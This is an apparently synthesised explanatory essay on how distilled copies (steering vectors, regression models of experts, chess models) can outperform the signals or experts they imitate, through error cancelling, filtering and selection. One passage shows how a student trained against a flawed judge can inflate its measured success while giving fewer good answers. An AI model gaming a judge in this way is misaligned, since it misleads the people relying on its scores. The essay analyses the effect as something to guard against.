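# When a Distilled Copy of a Control Signal Is More Reliable Than the Original

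## Control signals, their copies and what reliability means

A control signal is an input that determines how a system should behave. Examples include a prompt for a language model, the labels on a training set, and the judgment of an expert on whom a hospital relies. Such signals can be slow, costly or awkward to use, so people often replace them with a copy, which they make by training a cheaper component to imitate examples of what the signal produces. In several documented cases the copy has done better than the original, even though one would expect copying to lose a little quality.

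This is odd, because a copy trained only on a signal seems to have no information beyond what the signal provides. *Transcendence*, a study of chess models by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), sets out to refute the common assumption that a model trained to imitate human experts can at best match them. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) raises the same possibility for prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte train a small component to imitate a prompt's effect on a language model, and they suggest that the copy may surpass the prompt if it is trained only on cases where the prompt worked. The paper's lay summary says the copy "can in principle outperform prompting on average". Prompting does leave room for improvement. When Heyman and Vandeputte put formatting instructions into the prompts of four open models, the models complied between 62% and 86% of the time, depending on the model.

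### Teachers, students and steering

In machine learning, the source is called the teacher and its copy is called the student. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs, probabilities or internal activations. The choice matters because an output alone carries much less information than the teacher's probabilities. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives the example of an expert who turns right. A student trained on the full distribution receives the probability of every turn the expert might have taken, as well as the label "turn right". The survey uses "distillation" only for training on the full distribution, but people working on language models also use it for training on outputs alone.

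A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Prompt steering changes those probabilities by adding instructions or examples to the input, without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

Activation steering also leaves the weights alone, but it works on the inside. As text passes through the model, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the activations, and the residual stream is the running list that one layer hands on to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the experimenter adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

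$$\mathbf{A}' = \mathbf{A} + \alpha\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the activations at one token, $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector acts. When $\alpha = 0$, the vector has no effect. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text starts to lose coherence.

The usual way to find $\mathbf{z}$ is to run the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) did this with a model's own attempts at mathematics problems, comparing those that reached a correct answer within a length limit with all the others. They then had an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continue from the openings of attempts that had failed or run too long. With the vector,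 66.0% of the continuations ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.6% without it. The result is somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient on the same pool of problems, but that selection is unlikely to explain all of such a large effect.

Prompts also change activations, which is why they can be distilled. Heyman and Vandeputte run the same response through the model twice, with and without the prompt, and subtract the activations. The difference is the prompt's effect at each token, and they train a component called a Prompt Steering Replacement to reproduce it.

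### How close a copy is

To train a student on probabilities one needs a measure of how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher with probabilities $P$ and a student with probabilities $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a case with two outcomes. The teacher follows an instruction with probability 0.8 and ignores it with probability 0.2; for the student the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

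$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.2301 - 0.1386 = 0.0915$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and swapping student and teacher in the calculation above gives about 0.105. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains why the direction matters. The divergence from teacher to student, used above, penalises the student for giving low probability to any output that is likely under the teacher. The reverse divergence penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but ignores likely teacher outputs that the student never produces.

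A student that follows the instruction with probability 0.95 has a divergence from the teacher of about 0.140. By this measure it is a worse copy than the student at 0.6, although anyone who wanted the instruction followed would prefer it. KL divergence measures fidelity to the teacher, and a perfectly faithful student of this teacher follows the instruction only 80% of the time. A student that beats its teacher must therefore behave differently from it somewhere, which leaves the question of why those differences would improve reliability more often than reduce it.

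### What counts as more reliable

Here, a copy is more reliable than the original if it succeeds on a larger share of inputs that played no part in its training. A judge is the program, model or person that scores outputs to determine success, and filtering means keeping only the examples that a judge accepts. Heyman and Vandeputte use one judge for whether a response shows the wanted attribute and another for whether it is coherent, and they generally drop training examples that score below 0.5 on either. The first judge is a format-checking script for formatting instructions and a language model for personality traits.

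"Reliability" has other meanings, and a copy can improve on one of them without succeeding more often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep all four separate from the success rate. Their measure of consistent outcomes on a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. This is reasonable for a measure of consistency, since an operator can plan around a failure that always happens. But low variance is not evidence of success, and a student that always fails would score higher than a teacher that fails only some of the time.

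Steering vectors usually need less data than retraining a model and take little computation to apply, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. That may be reason enough to use them even where they succeed less often than a prompt. Malicious text in the input can override a prompt, and a long conversation can dilute it. A copy that acts on the activations may hold up better, but finding out requires testing it on hostile or very long inputs, because its average score on ordinary inputs doesn't measure this.

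### Random and systematic error

Whether copying can help depends a good deal on the kind of error the teacher makes. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

Suppose a clinician measures a 10 mm lesion four times and records 13, 9, 14 and 12 mm. The average is 12, so the systematic error is +2 mm. The random errors around that average are +1, −3, +2 and 0, which sum to zero. The clinician's mean squared error is therefore 7.5, with 4 (2²) from the systematic error and 3.5 from the random errors. A student that fits the four readings with the best single number will settle on 12. Its squared error is 4, lower than the clinician's 7.5, but more readings with the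 same systematic error won't reduce it further.

When a teacher's outputs are choices rather than measurements, the most common answer plays the role of the average. If a teacher picks the right option out of four 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, the most common of many answers is almost always right. If it instead picks the same wrong option the other 60% of the time, the most common answer is almost always wrong, though the teacher's accuracy is still 40%. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of error in language models by asking the same question at least thirty times. They call the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer bias and the inconsistent remainder variance, and they report the fraction of the total error that is variance.

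*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that this fraction counts all of a model's error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct, so a model that errs once in a hundred tries can score as almost entirely incoherent. This seems a fair criticism of using the fraction to describe a model's character. It matters less for copying, because a student could remove errors that disappear when one takes the most common answer. However, the fraction doesn't show how much error there was to begin with.

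### Where a gain could come from

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the puzzle a mathematical form. Let $X$ be whatever makes answers to the task right or wrong, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained student. If training has no access to $X$ except through $D$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about one variable that the other removes. This is the data processing inequality. It implies that a model trained on its own unfiltered outputs cannot gain information about the task. If some outside signal $S$ also shapes the training, the ceiling rises by $I(X;S \mid D)$, the information that $S$ adds to what the data already held.

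The data processing inequality is less restrictive than it appears. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) counts it among the "apparent paradoxes" of information theory because it ignores limits on computation: a deterministic process can increase the information that a learner with limited time can extract. The inequality also limits the copy only to the information in the whole data set, and the copy needs only to beat the success rate of a single answer from the teacher. This is possible because a large set of mediocre answers can contain a very good one.

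A student may be more reliable than its teacher when fitting many of the teacher's answers cancels random errors and keeps what the answers have in common. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right and made mistakes independently. The model answered more than 80% of queries correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but stayed close to the experts' level when it sampled from its full distribution.

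It may gain by selecting successes, when a judge discards the teacher's failures and the student imitates a better sample of behaviour than the teacher produces on average. The judge is then the outside signal $S$. (Abreu and colleagues use "skill selection" for something else, namely experts who write more often about what they know, with no judge involved.)

The student may also gain from knowledge it already has. In that case, the teacher's labels mainly identify the task, and the student performs it using abilities from earlier training. Hopes that weak supervisors can train stronger models rest largely on this possibility. The inequality does not rule it out, because earlier training gave the student access to $X$ through a route other than $D$.

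Finally, the gain may be an artefact of measurement. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on personality traits and on formatting, the judges that filter the training examples also score the results. Suppose a prompt yields 70 good answers in 100, 10 bad ones that the judge accepts and 20 that it rejects. A student that yields 65 good answers, 30 bad ones that the judge accepts and 5 that it rejects will have a measured success rate of 95% against the prompt's 80%, even though it gives fewer good answers. Random noise in the judge is less of a danger. Li and colleagues had a model judge score 1,000 responses sixteen times each, and it returned the same verdict on every criterion for only 24% of them. Training against that judge still worked, which they attribute to the disagreements having no common direction. Mistakes that the judge repeats are more harmful because a student can learn them.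 A script that counts sections makes few such mistakes about their number, but a language model asked whether a reply is sycophantic may make many. Scoring the student with a judge that did not choose its training examples can reveal them.

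## Regression models that outperform the experts they copy

The longest record of copies that outperform their originals comes from psychology. Since the 1960s, researchers have fitted linear regressions to the judgments of clinicians, loan officers and admissions committees, and the regressions have often predicted outcomes better than the people did. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews the technique. The name refers to forecasters lifting themselves by their own bootstraps, not to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

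An analyst describes each case by a few numbers, which psychologists call cues, and asks an expert to judge a large set of cases. An ordinary regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

$$Y' = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_nX_n$$

Here $Y'$ is the predicted judgment and the $X$s are the cues. The expert is the teacher and the equation is the student, fitted to the teacher's unfiltered judgments without using the true outcomes.

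### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed data that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had diagnosed roughly half the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum should miss.

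Goldberg fitted one regression to each clinician's ratings, then correlated both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses. This correlation, called validity, averaged .28 for the clinicians and .31 for their models. Individual clinicians ranged from .14 to .39. Of the 29 models, 25 were more valid than the clinician they copied, and the other four trailed by at most about .01.

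Those figures come from the cases Goldberg used to fit the models, so he repeated the comparison on new ones. Models fitted to half the profiles beat their clinicians on the other half in 86% of comparisons. The share was 79% for models fitted to a seventh of the profiles (123 patients) and 72% for those fitted to a tenth (86 patients). The average advantage fell only from .03 to .02. But the models do need some data. Among 200 patients from one setting, all 29 models beat their clinicians when Goldberg fitted and tested them on the full 200, but models fitted to 33 patients and tested on the other 167 did so in only 62% of comparisons.

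The gain is therefore real but small, and it leaves a mediocre predictor. A regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached .46.

### When the model wins

The lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the expert's judgment and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. The lens model equation breaks the expert's validity into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

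Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate the terms with physicians who estimate from biopsy slides how long cancer patients will live:

- $r_a$, achievement, is the correlation between the physician's estimates and the months that patients actually survived.
- $R_e$, predictability, is the correlation between actual survival and the best linear prediction of it from the features of the slides.
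- $R_s$, consistency, is the correlation between the physician's estimates and the best linear prediction of those estimates from the same features.
- $G$, linear knowledge, is the correlation between the two sets of linear predictions. It is high when the physician weights the features much as nature does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the physician has valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the features misses.

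A model of the expert applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its $R_s$ is 1, the second term vanishes and its validity is $G R_e$. Subtracting the expert's validity gives the model's advantage:

$$\Delta = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model outperforms the expert when the first term is larger than the second, that is, when the expert loses more through inconsistency than they gain from knowledge outside the linear rule. If $C$ is zero and $G R_e$ is positive, the model outperforms any expert who is inconsistent.

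For Goldberg's typical clinician, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ .46, $R_s$ .77 and $C$ .08, and the two square roots were .89 and .64. The first term is then .68 × .46 × .23 ≈ .072 and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 ≈ .046. The difference is .026, close to the .028 that Goldberg reports; rounding and averaging across clinicians account for the gap. With the other values fixed, $C$ would have to exceed about .13 for the clinicians to outperform their models. The clinicians did better in one group of 181 patients, where $C$ was .19 and $G$ only .24. Their average validity was .20, against .13 for their models.

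How much of the gain comes from removing random error depends on what lowers $R_s$. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) closely relate $R_s$ to "occasion noise", the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. But $R_s$ also falls when an expert consistently follows a nonlinear rule. Goldberg cites earlier work in which linear equations predicted experts' judgments about as well as the experts' own repeated judgments did, which suggests that most of the shortfall in $R_s$ is random.

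When he averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, their validity rose to .35, while a model fitted to the average reached only .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so $1-R_s$ fell from .23 to .11 and a regression had little left to remove. The regression still lost the nonlinear knowledge, for which $C$ had risen to .13. This is the expected result if the models of single clinicians gained by cancelling random error. Averaging 29 clinicians also worked better than copying one, although all 29 would have to rate every new patient.

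In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour. They concluded that the judges appear to treat noise as signal.

### Random weights as a control

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the natural explanation of these results, that experts follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and a regression extracts the principles. He withdrew it a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong". He had tested what would happen if the weights came from no expert. He and a research assistant built 10,000 models for each of five tasks. The assistant set the sign of each cue so that a higher score predicted a higher outcome, then drew the sizes of the weights at random. The table gives average validities.

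| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
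| Assigned value of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

On Goldberg's data, random weights recover about two-thirds of the model's advantage over the clinicians, although this fraction is very rough because the differences are so small. On the three academic tasks, random weights do at least as well as the models of the people, so those results don't show that copying anyone's weights helped. On the ellipse task, however, random weights only equal the participants, and the models of the participants do better than both. The participants had practised for days and learned the correct value after each trial, so it makes sense that copying their weights helped.

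Random weights still depend on human knowledge, because someone chose the cues and knew whether each should raise or lower the prediction. But they remove the expert's view of how much each cue matters. (Shuffled contexts serve a similar purpose in work on distilled prompts.) Dawes explains the result by arguing that this view matters surprisingly little. Suppose the best prediction is $2x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3 - x_4$, and someone reverses the emphasis and uses $x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 2x_4$. If the four cues are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two predictions still correlate at .80. If the two cues with positive weights are positively correlated with each other, and so are the two with negative weights, the predictions agree even more closely.

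Equal weights beat random ones for a reason similar to the cancelling of random error. The equally weighted model is the average of all the random models, and an average of several valid predictors is more valid than those predictors typically are on their own. Dawes was still reluctant to abandon the idea that a model can "distil the essence" of an expert's knowledge, and the results for the ellipses give that idea some support.

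A random linear model differs from a person both in being linear and in treating every case alike. Yu and Kuncel (2020) separated these two differences in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*. They used three sets of records, covering 847 candidates for management jobs, in which psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions and then overall. The overall ratings correlated with later job performance at .17, .16 and .13. Predictions made with random positive weights, held fixed across candidates, had average correlations of .18, .34 and .24. When Yu and Kuncel drew new weights for each candidate, the averages fell to .09, .16 and .12. Each of those predictions is still a weighted sum with the right signs, so inconsistency must account for the lost half of the validity.

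The comparison with the psychologists is harder to interpret because each had assessed too few candidates for a separate analysis, so Yu and Kuncel pooled their assessments. Differences in standards between psychologists may therefore lower the validity of the overall ratings, in addition to any inconsistency in each psychologist's own judgments.

### How large the gain is in other studies

Armstrong found eleven direct comparisons between experts and models of those experts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. In later, much larger meta-analyses, the average gain was slightly under 0.1 in correlation.

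*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects results for 259 task environments from 78 papers. People's judgments had a mean validity of .55, against .64 for models of those judgments. The gain was .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. The lens model equation accounts for much of this pattern, since $C$ averaged .17 in the studies of experts and .03 in those of novices. The gain was also smaller when people had to find the cues themselves and when the cues overlapped. These averages probably overstate the gain somewhat. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, many of which left no room for knowledge beyond the cues, and the gain in field studies was .06. Karelaia and Hogarth also computed $G R_e$ from published statistics without testing the models on new cases.

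*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave participants feedback, because people seldom get it in ordinary work. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models' average gain over the people they copied was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The gain was .12 for novices (.03 to .20) and .03 for experts (−.07 to .10), so on these data the gain over experts could be zero.

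| Field | All | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | .00 | .01 | one task only |
| Business | .02 | .02 | .00 |
| Education | .11 | .04 | .13 |
| Psychology | .14 | .03 | .29 |
| Other | .13 | .00 | .14 |

The differences between fields mostly reflect who made the judgments. Nearly everyone in the medical studies was an expert, while most of the judges in the education studies were students. The psychology average depends heavily on one experiment in which eight students predicted other people's test scores from interviews and written profiles, with gains as high as .73 on one task. Without that experiment, the psychology average drops to about .02 and the overall average to about .06.

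Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar flaws. This raised the estimated gain from .07 to .23 and reversed the order of experts and novices, putting experts (.22) ahead of novices (.17), so the effect of expertise remains unsettled. The corrected figures estimate what the correlations would be with better measurements, so a hospital or bank applying such a model to its existing data shouldn't expect a gain of .23.

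The model does not always outperform the people it copies. Kaufmann and Wittmann count ten tasks in which it was no better, but in their task-by-task results it did worse in eleven and tied in six.

### Errors the model keeps and knowledge it loses

A regression on an expert's judgments keeps the expert's systematic errors. Armstrong describes a study from 1917 in which experienced judges of corn rated 500 ears in spring to predict the harvest. A model of a typical judge matched the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the yield, because the judges gave too much weight to ear length. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at .49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but actual assaults correlated with suspiciousness at −.03. A model of these psychiatrists would make the same mistake. Goldberg quotes a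 warning from 1965 that if experts share a misconception about a cue, the model inherits it.

In the lens model equation, a shared misconception lowers $G$, which makes both the expert and the model less accurate. The model can therefore still outperform the expert when both do badly. The exception is when the expert's rule tends to predict the opposite of what happens, so that $G$ is negative. Applying the rule consistently then makes predictions worse, and the expert benefits from sometimes departing from it. Armstrong gives the example of peer review, where reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so researchers who have one should hope that the reviewers are unreliable.

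Armstrong's one case of the models doing worse than the experts comes from the Israeli military, where 116 interviewers had rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts. The interviewers' ratings correlated with later disciplinary trouble at .230 and the models' predictions at .216. Armstrong attributes the difference to the interviewers' preference for independent-minded recruits, a trait with no obvious bearing on discipline, and to the models' consistent use of this wrong rule. This can't fully explain the result, because the interviewers applied the rule too, and since both correlations were in the right direction, consistency alone should have helped the models. The interviewers probably also noticed something useful that their scores on the models' six cues didn't capture.

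Experts sometimes outperform their models only because the regression fits poorly. In a 1976 study of 43 loan officers who predicted bankruptcies, only 23% of the models beat the officer they copied. Goldberg showed that a few extreme values in the financial cues had distorted the fit. After he transformed the data, the share rose to 72%.

The clearest example of lost knowledge is what Meehl called a broken-leg cue. A model that predicts races from horses' records can't account for a broken leg that anyone at the track would see. Yu and Kuncel reply that such cues are rare by definition and that people who look for them tend to find too many. Armstrong knew of no study in which they had caused serious problems, but he also notes that researchers had tested the method almost entirely on sets of cases that each came from a single period, so conditions had little chance to change after the model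 was fitted.

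## A chess model stronger than the players it imitates

A regression gives one prediction per case, so it automatically leaves out the expert's random error. A generative model, such as a language model, learns a probability for each possible output, including its teachers' mistakes. If it samples outputs at those probabilities, it repeats the mistakes about as often as the teachers made them.

Zhang and colleagues used chess to study how a generative model can achieve transcendence, their term for when a model trained to imitate a group of experts outperforms the best of them. They were the first to study it systematically, but they name as inspiration an earlier chess model that had already done it, Maia 1. It learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently played at about 1500. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compared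 playing against it to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

### How the models learned and how well they played

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The training data came from about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and an average player on the site is rated around 1500. The models received no picture of the board, no rules, no player ratings and no reward. Each record includes the game's result, but only after the last move, so the result was not available to a model when it predicted a move.

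Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but only at low temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model favour its most likely outputs. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

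Comparing these ratings with human ones is slightly unfair, because people on Lichess usually play against a clock and sometimes lose on time. This difference can't explain the result by itself, since the same models also played without a clock at higher temperatures and did not pass their ceilings.

### Why exact imitation never beats the best expert

Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts, each of whom gives every possible output some probability, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on the test inputs. A model $\hat f$ achieves transcendence if

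$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Suppose that each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given input. A model with unlimited data and capacity then learns the plain average of the experts' probabilities. Average reward is linear in those probabilities, so

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this as their first proposition. If three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a perfect imitator of the three finds it 50% of the time. The imitator does better than the weakest player but can never do better than the strongest.

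### Low temperature as a majority vote

Sampling at a low temperature changes the learned probabilities before the model picks an output. In the usual form, a temperature $\tau$ turns the probability $p(y)$ of each output into

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 0.1 the first move has a probability of over 99%. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the chess experiments, the model almost always plays its most likely move. If the model imitates many players equally, that is the move with the most support, so low-temperature sampling amounts to a vote among the players.

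Consider one expert who faces 20 legal moves, of which one is best. Half the time the expert plays the best move, and half the time picks at random among all 20. The expert then finds the best move with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.525$$

and plays each of the other 19 with probability 0.025. An exact copy also succeeds 52.5% of the time, but a copy that always plays the most likely move succeeds every time. This gain needs no crowd, because a single expert's random errors are enough.

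Shared errors have the opposite effect. If 60% of players make the same blunder in some position and the other 40% find the best move, an exact copy blunders 60% of the time, while a copy that always plays the most likely move blunders every time. Anderson and colleagues show one such position, where the Maia models predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

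A large group also helps when its members make different systematic errors. Suppose one player finds the best move 45% of the time and otherwise plays wrong move A, while another finds it 45% of the time and otherwise plays wrong move B. Each player's most common move is wrong. Averaging the two gives the best move 45% and each wrong move 27.5%, so the best move wins the vote. An error that is systematic within one person can therefore be random across people, and it will cancel if the model learns from enough of them.

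By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes List and Goodin's extension of the theorem to votes among several options, where each voter only needs to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

### Decisive positions and varied players

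Chess does not quite fit this theory, which assumes that every expert has something to contribute on every input. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so no group of players has already chosen moves in it. The model has to treat similar positions alike, which makes its choice a vote among players who faced comparable positions. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that it can do this. They found that positions with similar chances of winning tend to lie close together in the model's internal representation.

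To find where the gain arises, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each. The low-temperature moves had an average winning probability of 39.95%, against 37.80% for the alternatives, and matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, against 22.6%. The gain was uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions, and they conclude that the model improves mainly by avoiding blunders at a few key points. This is plausible because one lost queen can decide a game, although gains above five points aren't dramatic next to an average of 2.15.

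They attribute the failed model's performance to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To test this, they measured how much players' moves vary in positions that occur more than 100 times, on a scale from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (all legal moves are equally common). The average variation fell as the rating ceiling rose.

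This is only weak evidence for the explanation. Common positions are mostly openings, where players' moves may vary because of taste as much as error, and three models is a small sample. All three also ended up near 1500, which might be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

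A small simulation gives better support. Five artificial experts each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes, and a linear model learned from their labels. The model outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Even here, larger distortions make the experts worse as well as more varied, which leaves the model more room to improve on them.

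Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu and colleagues call the chess mechanism "skill denoising" and add two others, "skill selection" and "skill generalization." They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, with some facts replaced by false ones. The denoising experiment used 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts.

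In skill selection, experts write more often about what they know. The average is then no longer uniform, and the proof that exact imitation can't win no longer applies. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training text in their own field, an exact copy scores

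$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If each instead wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, the copy would score only 42%. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is an expert's expected reward on a question and $g$ is the probability that this expert supplied the answer to it. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

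In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of some of them. With enough experts, the model answered almost every query correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy also rose as experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but they seem to have drawn each expert's false facts separately, so some of the gain may come from denoising.

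Skill generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer received, but the question asks which award the film's writer received. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined questions that a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. Varying the wording of the facts raised its accuracy to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the writer's name. But Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem into one of selection, because some expert can answer each step.

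Their theoretical argument is that combining facts becomes the simpler solution once the number of combined examples to memorise exceeds the number of separate facts plus a fixed overhead for learning to combine them. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, this condition holds unless the overhead is very large. An accuracy of 34% suggests that a preference for simplicity explains only part of what such models learn.

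Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives an earlier, similar taxonomy. It lists noise, specialization and interpolation, which roughly match the three kinds, as well as better prior assumptions and tacit knowledge. It also distinguishes several standards for outperforming people, from having a smaller error than the average person to having a smaller error than whichever person does best on each question. Transcendence falls between these because it requires beating the best single expert overall. Denoising and selection can achieve that, but in Cunningham's analysis the strictest standard requires interpolation, better prior assumptions or tacit knowledge.

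### Tests outside chess

Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. This confirms that lowering the temperature can remove errors, but it can't show transcendence without the scores of the people whose writing the models imitate.

*Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025) compares a student model directly with its teacher, GPT-4o. GPT-4o sorted plotted curves into ten shapes, and the smaller student trained on its answers for 9,000 curves. On new curves, GPT-4o was right 80.2% of the time and the student 93.1%. The errors that cancelled out were scattered among similar curves, most of which GPT-4o had labelled correctly. They were not changes of answer on the same curve, because GPT-4o ran at temperature zero.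 GPT-4o also made one consistent error, labelling a recognisable group of cubic curves as sigmoid (S-shaped), and the student learned to do the same.

Fujimura and colleagues also made artificial labels, with 80% correct and the rest wrong at random. A student trained on these reached 99.5% accuracy. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels reached only 93.1%, even though those labels were slightly more accurate, at 81.7%. The lower score is probably due to the pattern in GPT-4o's errors. With only 40% of labels correct, the student averaged 47.2%. The right label was still about six times as common as any particular wrong one, so a vote among the labels would have been right nearly every time, but training on a limited number of examples did not reproduce that result.

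Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems by always choosing the most likely next character. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it solved 35.5%. In a related experiment, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

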